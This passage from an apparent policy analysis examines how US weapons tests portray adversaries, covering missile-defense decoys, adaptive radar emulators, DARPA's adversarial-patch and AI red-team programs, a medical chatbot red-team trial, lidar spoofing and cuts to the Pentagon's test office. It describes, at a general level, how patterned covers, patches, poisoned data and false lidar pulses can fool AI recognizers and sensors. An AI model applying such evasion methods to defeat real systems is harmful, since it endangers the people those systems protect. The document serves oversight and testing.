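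US intelligence agencies judged in a 1999 National Intelligence Estimate that countries developing ballistic missiles would also develop responses to American defenses, and could have them "by the time they flight test their missiles". Eleven physicists and engineers working for the Union of Concerned Scientists and a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined that judgment in *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000). They conceded that there was little or no direct evidence of such work in the countries concerned, so they asked what a country able to build a long-range missile could also build to protect it. They called this "THINKINT", intelligence by thinking, and looked for the simplest countermeasures that might work.

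They concluded that any of three countermeasures would defeat the planned system. An attacker with biological or chemical weapons could split each load among a hundred or more bomblets, too many to intercept. An attacker with a nuclear warhead could surround it with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen, which would reduce its infrared emission by a factor of at least a million, so that the kill vehicle would detect it too late to steer into it. The attacker could also put the warhead inside a balloon of aluminized plastic and release it among many similar empty balloons.

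The balloon is the closest parallel to the patterned cover. It is hard to make a decoy that looks like a warhead to every sensor, so the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy, a method called anti-simulation. This works because the defense has to commit to particular sensors years ahead, and the attacker can then hide whatever those sensors measure.

An attacker can also release more objects than the defense can intercept. The Pentagon planned to have 100 interceptors in the expanded first version of the system and to fire up to four at each target. At four per target, 100 interceptors are enough for 25 objects, so a single missile that released 25 empty balloons and one containing a warhead would exceed the system's capacity.

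Firing four interceptors may also help less than it seems. Designers reportedly expected each one to have an 85 percent chance of a hit. If the four fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is:

1 − (1 − 0.85)⁴ ≈ 99.95%

But all four interceptors carry the same kind of sensor. Sessler and colleagues point out that a countermeasure that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too, and then four interceptors are little better than one. A service that sent four drones with the same recognizer over the same patterned cover would also have this problem.

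### What engineers knew before each test

Officials had described several earlier flight tests as evidence that the defense could handle decoys, so Sessler and colleagues examined how the testers had set up those flights. The table lists the intercept tests with balloons that they examined, plus one from July 2000 that Kadish (2000) described to Congress in *Statement of Lieutenant General Ronald T. Kadish, USAF*. Kadish directed the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, which ran the program.

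| Test | Objects near the dummy warhead | What engineers knew in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Two balloons, 2.2 meters wide, tethered to it | Which of the three objects to hit, from their positions | Hit |
| March 1992 | One balloon, about 20 meters away | The infrared signatures of both objects, recorded in the previous test | Missed by several meters |
| October 1999 | One 2.2-meter balloon and the craft that released the warhead | That the warhead would be the smallest and faintest object | Hit |
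| January 2000 | The same | The same | Missed after the sensor's cooling failed |
| July 2000 | The same, but the balloon apparently did not deploy | The same | Kill vehicle never separated from its rocket |

In the 1991 test, the kill vehicle did not have to distinguish the warhead from decoys. It had to do so in 1992 and missed because the balloon was farther from the warhead than the engineers expected. The two failures in 2000 were mechanical, so they provide no evidence about decoys.

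The October 1999 test is the best evidence for the defense, but it is fairly weak. Sessler and colleagues compare this kind of test to telling people that the warhead is red and the decoys are blue, then asking them to point to the warhead. In a real attack, the enemy would choose how the warhead and decoys look. Even with the advance information, the kill vehicle at first detected only the balloon, not the warhead. A prototype radar that observed the test but did not guide the interceptor briefly identified a decoy as the warhead.

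The program manager, Brigadier General William Nance, nevertheless called the targets "more than representative" of what a rogue state might use. That is hard to reconcile with the 1999 estimate, unless one assumes that such a state would build decoys without trying to match them to the warhead.

### How the expected enemy became an easier one

The intelligence agencies had not ruled out good decoys, so the assumed threat must have become weaker between their estimate and the tests. Sessler and colleagues suspected that this happened in the program's own threat assessment, a forerunner of today's VOLT report, and in the accompanying requirements. They inferred this from the test plans and other public evidence because both documents were classified.

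An August 2000 report by the operational test office was more specific. The Pentagon withheld it from Congress for more than eight months, and the Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology* (2001) reproduces parts of it. The contract required the first version of the system to work only against "unsophisticated" countermeasures. The strict definition of that word excluded tumbling warheads and non-spherical balloons, so the test program could omit both, although the office thought they seemed simple to make.

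Testers could leave out egg-shaped balloons by testing against a definition that did not cover them, without anyone having to claim that an enemy could not make one.

The office wanted the program to stop using the large balloon, which it said did not mimic the test warhead "in any way". It also asked for a "pop quiz" flight, in which testers would release several decoys that resembled the warhead on radar and give the radar's operators only limited information about them beforehand. It wanted operational tests to stop using rehearsed engagements in which the defense knew the targets, their path and the launch time.

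An existing red team, the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, could have supplied the decoys for such a test. The program gave young scientists, engineers and officers nine to twelve months to build and try out countermeasures using published research and commercial parts. They had no special training in missile defense, and the rules barred them from asking outside engineers for advice. That probably put them at a disadvantage to a real opponent's engineers, so anything they built was good evidence of what an opponent could build.

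But the missile defense organization funded and controlled the team, and a decoy that worked would make the organization's main program look bad. The team's budget was about $4.5 million in fiscal 1999 and was planned to fall to $3.3 million the next year. An advisory board had found in 1996 that the program made little use of what its red teams learned. Sessler and colleagues wanted an agency outside the missile defense organization to run the team.

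The test office proposed that the Defense Intelligence Agency follow this team's experiments, work out which countries could develop and use the same technologies, and report back so that the team could plan its next designs. The same arrangement would suit a test of the drone against any feasible cover.

### The program's reply

Kadish answered that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the tests. Two flights in 1997 and 1998 had carried many more objects to test how well competing sensors could tell them apart. (Kadish counted a warhead, nine decoys and the craft that released them, while Sessler and colleagues counted nine objects in all.) The next three flights had to show that a kill vehicle could hit a warhead at very high speed, so the program cut the decoys to one balloon. He said harder targets would follow as the system matured.

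This argument makes sense for a developmental test, because a kill vehicle has to be able to steer before it is worth testing against confusing decoys. It does less to justify officials' plan to use the results in deciding that year whether to begin deployment. The test office noted that it was unusual to emphasize such a decision four or more years before operational testing would start.

Kadish also argued that a countermeasure can be difficult to build even if it is simple to describe. The balloon has to inflate in space, hide the warhead throughout the flight and match the empty balloons without disturbing the missile. Its weight also reduces the missile's range. Britain spent more than ten years and about $2 billion adding countermeasures to its submarine-launched missiles, and had to test them on American ranges. North Korea had no such ranges and no network of sensors to check whether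 a balloon worked.

The British example is somewhat persuasive, but Britain was trying to penetrate a major power's defenses, which is probably harder than defeating a small system with a few known sensors. Sessler and colleagues had already responded to the point about ranges, arguing that a country could test some countermeasures on the ground or from aircraft, where American intelligence would have trouble noticing, and might never flight-test them.

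The two sides also disagreed about how much the attacker needs to know. Kadish said that to have any confidence in a countermeasure, an attacker would need access to the defense's technology and an understanding of how its operators would use it. Sessler and colleagues thought published information was enough. But an attacker's doubts do little to protect the defender. A country that gives its balloons a 50 percent chance of working may still load them, and if they work, a city is destroyed. The same applies to the patterned cover, which is less risky to try because a launcher whose cover fails to fool the recognizer is no worse off than one under ordinary cloth.

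Kadish's main technical argument was that the system had several kinds of sensor. A cooled shroud might hide a warhead from infrared sensors, but the radars would still detect it and could send its position to the kill vehicle until moments before impact. The critics' case depends on the last part of the flight, when the vehicle needs its own sensor to make the final corrections. Neither side could settle this by analysis alone, and no test had covered it. For the drone, the equivalent would be adding a radar or heat sensor that the pattern does not affect. This would be an improvement if testers then let the enemy's engineers design against both the original sensor and the new one.

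An outside panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, took a position between the two sides. It found that the technology was available to meet the threat defined for the first version, but that the program needed to test discrimination beyond what that definition required. Kadish agreed and said such tests were planned.

### The tests since 2000

In September 2000, President Clinton declined to authorize deployment of the missile defense system. The George W. Bush administration then set a 2004 deadline and exempted the system from the usual rule that a weapon must pass its tests before the Pentagon buys it. The system, now called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

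The decoys seem to have changed much less. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025), no flight test of the system had included complex countermeasures as of 2021. When tests did include decoys, the designers made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. The October 1999 test had essentially the same setup. It is not public whether any test has used a tumbling warhead.

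Even with these targets, the interceptors hit in only 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the revision. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million. The Missile Defense Agency, which now runs the program, says one purpose of testing is to persuade other countries that their missiles would fail, which gives it a strong reason to avoid decoys that might fool the interceptor. Realistic testing would also multiply the cost. Sessler and colleagues calculated that testers would need at least 18 tests without a miss to be 95 percent confident of an 85 percent hit rate. They put the total at 100 or more tests, because each type of countermeasure would need its own series.

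The program has also come to rely less on the intelligence agencies. The American Physical Society group, citing GAO, reports that the Missile Defense Agency developed its threat models in-house, without validation by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that its special purchasing rules do not require it to consult the defense intelligence agencies. In 1999 the analysts expected harder decoys than the testers flew, and later the program could define the threat largely without them, so caution among analysts does not fully explain the easy decoys.

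The operational test office, DOT&E, has been careful not to claim more than the tests support. For fiscal 2016, it credited the system with a limited ability to defend the United States against small numbers of simple long-range missiles. It also repeated a complaint it had made every year since fiscal 2010, that the lack of accredited simulations limited what it could calculate. Its later conclusion, which the American Physical Society group quotes, is more favorable but still applies only to a few missiles "employing simple countermeasures". Readers who don't know how the testers chose the decoys may overlook how much the word "simple" limits that conclusion and notice only that the system can defend the country.

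The Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the physicists' first version, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The critics have not been proven fully right either. In June 2024 North Korea tested what it described as a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but the test probably failed. The physicists wrote in 2025 that North Korea had not yet demonstrated its countermeasures on a long-range missile. As far as outsiders can see, its progress has been slower than the 1999 estimate suggested. Still, a test program limited to observed decoys would have had almost nothing to fly for 25 years.

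### A radar that reacts to jamming

Electronic warfare is the contest over radio and radar signals. An aircraft can protect itself with a jammer, which sends noise or false echoes on an enemy radar's frequency so that the radar loses track of the aircraft. To test the jammer, someone has to supply a radar that represents the enemy's.

The cheapest way to simulate a radar in a test is to record a real one and play the signal back. A recording is good enough to check whether the aircraft recognizes the radar, but it is a poor test of the jamming because the signal doesn't change in response. A real radar would respond to effective jamming by changing frequency, altering its pulses or handing the target to another radar.

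A closed-loop emulator imitates that reaction. It receives the jamming along with the aircraft's echo, processes both as the enemy radar would, and sets its next signal based on the result. The jammer then has to respond to the new signal, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a jammer needs two seconds to find the radar's frequency, and the radar changes frequency after one second of jamming. In a one-minute test against a recording, the jammer finds the frequency once and blocks it for the remaining 58 seconds, or 97 percent of the time. Against a closed-loop emulator it has to start again after every second of success. If *d* is how long the radar puts up with jamming and *r* is how long the jammer takes to find it, then:

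share of time jammed = *d* / (*d* + *r*) = 1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 33%

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real effect on the developers' priorities. Halving the jammer's search time to one second raises the score from 33 to 50 percent against the emulator, but only from 97 to 98 percent against the recording, which hardly seems worth paying for.

Testers have a good deal of this equipment. DOT&E reports that in fiscal 2025 the Threat Resource Activity, its joint office with the Defense Intelligence Agency, finished more than 50 detailed closed-loop models of enemy systems that can take part in electronic warfare. The Activity and the test office also delivered 21 new emulators of two related types to test sites, and the Activity was working with intelligence agencies on models of 14 more threats. Testers can connect such emulators to a simulated air defense network to see whether jamming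 one radar helps an aircraft get past the rest. Programs that use this work include the F-35 fighter and the B-21 bomber.

This answers one objection to testing AI systems against an adaptive enemy, that its reactions are too unpredictable for a formal test. Testers have accepted radar emulators that react, and intelligence analysts have validated them. The analysts could do so because the real radar exists, and they can compare its reactions with the emulator's.

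### Known reactions and new attacks

The same comparison limits what an emulator may do. The Activity delivers one type called the Laboratory Intelligence Validated Emulator, and a validated copy of a radar with four frequencies should never use a fifth. DOT&E does not specify how its closed-loop models choose their reactions. They most likely reproduce the reactions analysts attribute to the real system, so they would represent only an enemy who chooses from known reactions.

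A known repertoire can still produce unexpected behavior. A radar that chooses among four frequencies for each of ten pulses has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences, most of which nobody will have observed. One of them may exploit a weakness in a particular jammer, but the radar has to search to find it, and a radar with a fixed set of reactions does not search.

A "cognitive" electronic warfare system does search, in the sense that it uses AI to learn from the engagement which signals work. At the end of fiscal 2025, the Activity was still developing models of cognitive threats, partly so that testers can evaluate American jammers that also learn. During that year it studied 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and produced 19 reports, which it collected in a compendium for testers and intelligence agencies. According to DOT&E, the reports cover the design of cognitive threat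 models, test environments that adapt, ways to measure the results, machine learning that continues during use, and policy.

Whether such a model could find a new attack depends mainly on what its designers let it change. If it can only choose among the four frequencies, it may learn a sequence that no one has seen, but it can't create a new kind of pulse. If it can shape each pulse freely, within the limits of the transmitter's power and electronics, it could produce a signal that isn't in any intelligence report. Engineers who design a patterned cover have similar freedom, since they use ordinary dyes in an arrangement that nobody has tried.

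A learning model is as hard to validate as a newly designed cover, and testers could handle it the same way, by checking the enemy's means (here its transmitter, computing power and switching speed) instead of each signal. The model may learn something different each time, so they would need to repeat the test and report the spread of results. They should also save a copy of the trained model, because otherwise they could not tell whether next year's jammer is better or was tested against an easier opponent.

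Testers could build a similar loop for the drone with a search program like the one Guo and colleagues used to hide aircraft under colored squares. The main difference is that a radar can change its signal many times in one engagement, while an army needs days to print and hang a new cover. Testers would therefore have to base the number of rounds on how often the enemy could see the results of its last attempt.

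## What has been tested, and who is left to test it

The best-known American tests of AI against a deliberate attacker took place in research programs and exercises, not in the operational tests that precede a weapon's full production. The research tests and exercises still give some idea of what testers could do to a system like the reconnaissance drone. Whether anyone will run such tests on it depends on how many qualified people are available, and the Pentagon has sharply cut the staff of its operational test office since May 2025.

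### Printed patches and a battlefield red team

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). The program produced public tools, including Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run the same attacks against different defenses.

GARD also supported one of the larger collections of physical attacks. Braunegg and colleagues at the nonprofit research company MITRE described it in *APRICOT* (2020). They printed patterned patches and took more than 1,000 photographs of them in public places, varying the distance, angle and light. Each patch was meant to make an object detector report something that wasn't there. The researchers designed the patches with full knowledge of one of three detectors, then tried them on that detector and on the other two.

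The patches could still produce the false object on the detector they were designed for, and sometimes on other detectors. But the effect was hard to maintain outdoors, and defenders could often flag the patches as anomalies. An army could use such a patch as a decoy by laying out a cloth sheet that a drone's recognizer identifies as a launcher, which would be cheaper than using an inflatable launcher. However, the three detectors were trained on public pictures of everyday objects, so the experiment is weak evidence of how any particular military recognizer would perform.

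DARPA's next program was closer to a military test. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) set out to build a red team for AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft that the services expected to field within about three years. Researchers had studied attacks on AI mostly in laboratories, and DARPA wanted to know which ones work in the field. The plan combined poisoned training data, physical patches and stolen models with cyberattack and electronic warfare.

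These are mostly the attacks that the department's manual on AI-enabled systems requires in live fire testing. The manual came out in December 2024, at about the time DARPA was setting up SABER. The department therefore required these attacks while it was still funding research on how to carry them out against real equipment, so a program manager who could not find a qualified team in 2025 had a reasonable excuse.

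### Red-teaming a medical chatbot

In January 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a trial it had run in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in three large language models. They tested the models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions, and recorded more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

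The participants wrote to the models and read the answers, as ordinary users do, so this was a black-box exercise. It was a sensible way to find out how a medical chatbot might mislead a doctor. A buyer can learn much less from it about a hostile state, because the participants were medical staff and most had no reason to know how to design an attack. The 800 findings also don't give a failure rate, because one fault found in 100 careful questions counts the same as one found on the first question.

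### Lasers against an autonomous vehicle

In its fiscal 2025 account, DOT&E described a test of the Army's Autonomous Transport System vehicle against an attack on its sensors as "upcoming," so it had no results to report. The Center for Countermeasures found a way to imitate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade the vehicle's lidar. The test was meant to help judge the vehicle's suitability and survivability. DOT&E did not specify how much the imitated enemy would know about the lidar or the software that interprets its data.

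That matters because lasers can attack a lidar in two quite different ways. A lidar sends out a pulse of light, times the echo and works out the distance:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

An echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) comes from an object about 15 meters away. An enemy can drown out the real echoes by shining a bright laser of the right wavelength at the sensor. The enemy needs to know the wavelength but nothing about the software.

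A more ambitious enemy could send back false pulses. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires registers as a point 15 meters ahead of the vehicle, and enough of these points might look like a wall. To place them well, the enemy would want to know how the model classifies groups of points as obstacles, much as the designer of a patterned cover wants the recognizer's weights.

"Degrade" fits the first attack better than the second. The test is still worth doing, because dazzling a sensor is simple and a vehicle that can't see should at least stop safely. But the vehicle could do well on the test without anyone having looked for a weakness in its model.

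### The cut to the operational test office

An official who wanted the harder version of such a test would often need support from the operational test office. On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. Hegseth also ordered the office to end its contractor support within seven days.

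Hegseth's memo said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and it put the savings at $300 million a year. Some critics suspected the real reason was Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense system. An official statement quoted by KTVZ denied this and said the decision had "everything to do with rooting out redundancies."

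The office later regained some posts. The table shows how the GAO report of June 30, 2026 divides the authorized civilian posts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
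| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 instead of 126, so it evidently leaves out some of the posts that existed before the cut.

Cyber assessment has nearly regained its former staffing, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts and air warfare fewer than half. The reconnaissance drone would most naturally fall under land or air warfare. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganization also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which seems the office most likely to have handled questions about testing AI.

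The office also has fewer programs to oversee, but its staff has shrunk more. In fiscal 2024 it had 265 programs, or two to three per civilian post, depending on whether one counts 126 posts or 89. With 173 programs and 45 posts, the ratio is nearly four to one. These ratios are only a rough guide to workload, since some posts are administrative and the count excludes military staff.

Staff who assess individual programs, called action officers, told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs in fields they did not know, or both. They particularly mentioned gaps in electronic warfare expertise. A work stoppage on the support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the department's raw test data, disrupted their access to those data for about two months. Some had trouble finding secure rooms for classified work.

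Much of this evidence comes from people who have an interest in a larger office, and GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. Defense News also notes that GAO identified a risk but confirmed no case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that testers had missed. Such a case would be hard to find so soon. If nobody tests the drone against patterned covers, its users may not learn that it can't find covered launchers until they go to war.

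The loss of expertise probably matters more than the number of posts. An action officer reviewing the drone's test plan has to notice that "evasion" means only nets and ask why the plan doesn't include a designed pattern. An officer who knows artillery but has never worked with machine learning could easily approve the plan because it contains the required word. Officers who have taken on extra programs also have less time to ask a specialist.

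The reorganization also removed the office's senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly with two-star generals. Senator Warren's office, citing GAO, notes that this rank had put them on more equal terms with the military leaders of weapon programs. The office gave the deputies' duties to action officers, who kept their other work. A general with a production deadline may find a junior official's case for an expensive extra test easier to ignore. The current director told GAO that work was under way to turn the deputy roles into more senior supervisory posts.

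### The case for a smaller office

Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, makes the best public argument for the change. Program managers complained that the office was a "black box" that gave opaque feedback and sometimes demanded new tests late in a program. Jones concedes that some of those demands revealed important problems, but says others caused rework without making clear what evidence would satisfy the office. Large, infrequent tests also suit software badly, because the software may change before the report comes out.

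The last point is strong in the drone's case because, if its developers retrain the recognizer every two months, the results of a single operational test will soon apply to a version no longer in use. Jones favored a proposal in the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2026 defense bill to create an alternative test pathway, at first only for software programs. The government would own the test data, the operational test office would have open access to them, and testing would continue throughout development.

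But the office would lose its power to approve a test plan in advance. If nobody had flown the drone over a patterned cover, the office could see this in the data and report it, but could not delay the test until someone made such a cover. Continuous data help with attacks that testers try, but somebody still has to think of the other attacks and have enough authority to insist on testing them.

Jones also expects the smaller office to give up many of its "anticipatory functions", meaning work on problems the law does not specifically require it to examine. Until recently, designed attacks on AI models were a problem of that kind. The services have larger staffs and could take over the work, but a service that wants the drone has less reason to look for ways to defeat it.

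The evidence that the old office slowed weapons down is mixed. A 2015 GAO study, which Jones cites fairly, found significant disagreements between the office and programs in fewer than 10 percent of cases from 2010 to 2014, usually with modest effects on cost and schedule. That figure would not include any cases where programs accepted demands they thought unreasonable without a formal dispute. Former senior officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cuts could speed up fielding but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

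In a November 2025 speech quoted by Defense News, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That makes sense if troops would otherwise wait years with nothing. A drone that finds launchers under nets is better than no drone, provided its users know that covers may defeat it. If nobody has tested it against covers, the extra risk passes to the troops without their knowledge.

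### Programs outside the list

In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the operational test office $10.6 million to oversee more programs on the middle tier, the fast track for buying weapons. GAO found that, as of February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier programs.

Some of the other 95 may not need much attention. The office's staff told GAO that programs had left the wider list because testing was complete, the department had canceled or merged them, or the office had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. But the action officers worried that the services could choose the fast track partly to avoid operational and live fire testing. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programs, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require it.

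An AI-enabled drone is a plausible candidate for the fast track because its software is developing quickly and the service wants the drone soon. If the drone is not on the list, the operational test office does not have to approve its test plan. The service's own testers could still include patterned covers, and a good test agency might, but if they left them out, no independent official would be in place to question the omission.

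Congress has pushed back. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Lawmakers also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of that year's spending law, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. That proposal is hard to reconcile with the funding requirement unless the office can carry out its duties on so much less money.

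The 2026 act also orders a department-wide policy on securing AI systems against threats such as tampering and poisoned data. This could help the drone indirectly by making contractors guard its weights and training images, but a security policy does not by itself require anyone to find out what an enemy could do with them if they were stolen.

The department has been slow to change its general test rules. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations after finding that the department's test policies for major and middle-tier programs largely lacked practices such as involving testers early. According to GAO, the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of them. Early involvement lets testers of an AI system get access to the model written into the contract, so a delay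 in adopting this practice may leave later testers without the weights.

### Three of ten responsible AI posts

AI testing lacked settled methods even before it was short of staff. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The committee recommended that the service appoint a general or a civilian of similar rank to champion the work. The Defense Department's 2024 manual has since given every service some common rules, but it lets each program decide how strong the simulated attacker should be.

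A service that needs help applying those rules might turn to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Its Responsible AI Division has the job of speeding up the use of AI by building trust in it, partly through test and evaluation, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026). "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that only three of the division's ten authorized posts were filled as of February 2026. That month, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department.

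The services and laboratories have their own AI test engineers in addition to these three people. But a small central team can do little to share what one service learns with the others. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), summarizing GAO, reports that the Responsible AI Working Council, the forum for sharing such lessons, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that gap, Air Force officials had difficulty getting information on other organizations' practices while building their own system for governing AI. Two years earlier, the National Academies had told them they lacked a standard process for testing it.

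GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said their project had no requirements that matched the responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the project's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects can't represent all 378, but the answers on monitoring are still worrying for a system like the drone. The first sign that an enemy has a cover that works may be a slow fall in the number of launchers the drone reports.

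GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's role and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. In August 2025, it had already moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. That official also sets policy for developmental testing, so the move could make it easier to include attacks on AI models in early tests. It also means the head of the office no longer reports directly to the Deputy Secretary, while the department's January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes speed.

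### Taking down the test reports

Outsiders used to follow some of this through the operational test office's annual reports. At the end of July 2026, the office took down the links to 25 years of them. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered this, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Readers now officially need a military access card, which requires a background check. The office's description of the planned lidar test comes from one of these reports.

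The Pentagon, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, said adversaries could use AI to combine separate unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The concern has some merit, because an enemy's engineers could start from a public report that the drone misses launchers under a certain kind of pattern, and AI has made it much quicker to search thousands of pages for such remarks.

Removing the reports was a poor way to deal with it, though. POGO, a watchdog group, found on August 17 that the files were still on the same website, open to anyone with the address, and posted its own links to them. Foreign intelligence services have also had up to 25 years to download them, so hiding the old reports mostly inconveniences American readers. Withholding future reports would keep more from an enemy. A Pentagon official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those would be published.

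Federal law already requires that if the Director's annual report is classified or restricted, Congress must receive an unclassified version at the same time. In a letter of August 12, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the law is meant to keep such a version public, and asked when the reports would return. They asked for answers to this and 25 other questions by August 26, including how the office chooses programs for its oversight list, whether defense companies had a say in the removals, and how the office would measure its own success if AI took over some of its staff's work.

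The public reports never fully described a weapon's weaknesses, and Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that they had become much less informative over the years. But for an AI-enabled system, even a short unclassified version could state whether the testers had used a designed attack and how much the simulated enemy knew, without describing the pattern that worked. If the report said only that the drone had passed its evasion test, members of Congress would have to ask for those details.

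To justify hiding the reports, the Pentagon also assumes a capable opponent that studies American weapons, collects scattered information about them and uses AI to find their weak points. It acted without waiting for proof that a particular country had done this. Testers could reasonably ask to fly the drone over covers designed by the same sort of opponent, without first having to prove that a particular country has made them.

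## Whether validated threats leave out attacks not yet seen

A program manager who does not want to fly the drone over designed covers can object that nobody has validated them as a threat. If the rules support that objection, testers could not insist on covers until the Pentagon changed the rules. If the objection only reflects how programs usually behave, a determined tester could include covers under the existing rules.

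### The argument in five steps

Critics have complained about late threat assessments and easy decoys, but none of them appears to have argued in full that the process leaves out whatever nobody has seen. The following version is a reconstruction from the rules and from those complaints:

1. Operational tests portray validated threats.
2. Analysts validate a threat only when they have evidence of an enemy's equipment, doctrine or programs.
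3. An attack designed against one model leaves no such evidence until someone makes it.
4. Analysts therefore cannot validate that attack in time for the test.
5. Testers leave attacks that nobody has validated out of the tests that count toward a fielding decision.

If all five statements are true, a weapon can reach troops without ever facing an attack designed for it.

The drone's schedule shows how this could happen. Suppose its developers finish training the recognizer 60 days before the operational test, and the test plan is due 30 days before the test. For the plan to include an enemy's cover, the enemy would have to get hold of the recognizer and design the cover, and American analysts would have to notice it, all within 30 days. If the design work alone takes three months, analysts will have nothing to notice until after the test.

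### Whether tests may portray only validated threats

Testers have long been required, in some form, to portray validated threats. The U.S. Army's *AR 381-11*, an early regulation on threat support, called for "Army-approved threat" in operational tests. DOT&E's *Threat Representation*, a guide to writing test plans, directs agencies that test space systems to insist on current, validated threat assessments. The Department of Defense manual on survivability now calls for operational testers to portray the enemy's most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action.

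But these passages set out what a test must contain and don't forbid anything else. DoD's manual on AI-enabled systems requires live fire testing to include evasion and several other attacks, whether or not any country has used them. It also requires operational test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, such as malicious data poisoning. A cover designed to make the recognizer fail arguably creates such a condition.

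Cooperative tests, which search openly for weaknesses, are even less restricted. Under the Department of Defense manual, the testers and the owner of the system or mission define the conditions, so an engineer could propose a designed cover without first getting an analyst's approval.

A defender of the five-step argument could fairly reply that none of this guarantees a designed attack in the most realistic test. A reluctant program could satisfy the evasion requirement with camouflage nets, and a cooperative test may show that a cover fools the recognizer without showing whether a unit in the middle of a mission would notice. Still, the rule makes validated threats a minimum, and programs treat them as a limit only out of habit.

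### What analysts need before they validate a threat

The public rules do not list the evidence that validation requires. The Defense Intelligence Agency's directive could be stricter, but the agency keeps it on a classified network, so outsiders cannot check it. The Department of Defense guidebook on acquisition intelligence defines a threat as "an adversary's intent, capability and opportunity" to target, exploit or compromise American technology, programs or information. An analyst could apply all three criteria to the patterned cover without having seen one. An army that hides its launchers has the intent, engineers who can repeat published experiments give it the capability, and a crashed drone would give it the opportunity.

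Analysts and planners also routinely consider future threats. An older U.S. Navy instruction required officials to specify systems that could defeat "projected foreign threats", and DOT&E wants test ranges to emulate future enemy capabilities and tactics as well as current ones. Elsewhere, DOT&E describes assessments of "stressing" foreign anti-ship missiles, including how they fly and how an enemy would use them.

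Lin (2012), in a law journal article, describes a well-known tendency among analysts to prepare worst-case estimates, because many feel obliged to show policymakers how bad things could get. If that tendency extended to camouflage, they would be more likely to exaggerate the covers than to ignore them.

A better reason to expect trouble with patterned covers is that their effect depends on the decision logic of an American recognizer, which analysts may never have examined. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), written by a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, distinguishes the parts of a threat that physics determines from "the subtle nuances of sensor operation or decision logic". Analysts can often define the physical parts much faster. For a patterned cover, they could quickly estimate how much cloth a launcher needs and which colors ordinary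 dyes can produce. But without knowing the recognizer's decision logic, a careful analyst might decline to validate the cover, even though no public rule requires a captured example.

So, at least on the public record, no rule requires evidence of equipment, doctrine or programs to validate a threat. Validators may usually expect such evidence in practice, but there is little public evidence that they do.

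### Whether an attack leaves traces before anyone makes it

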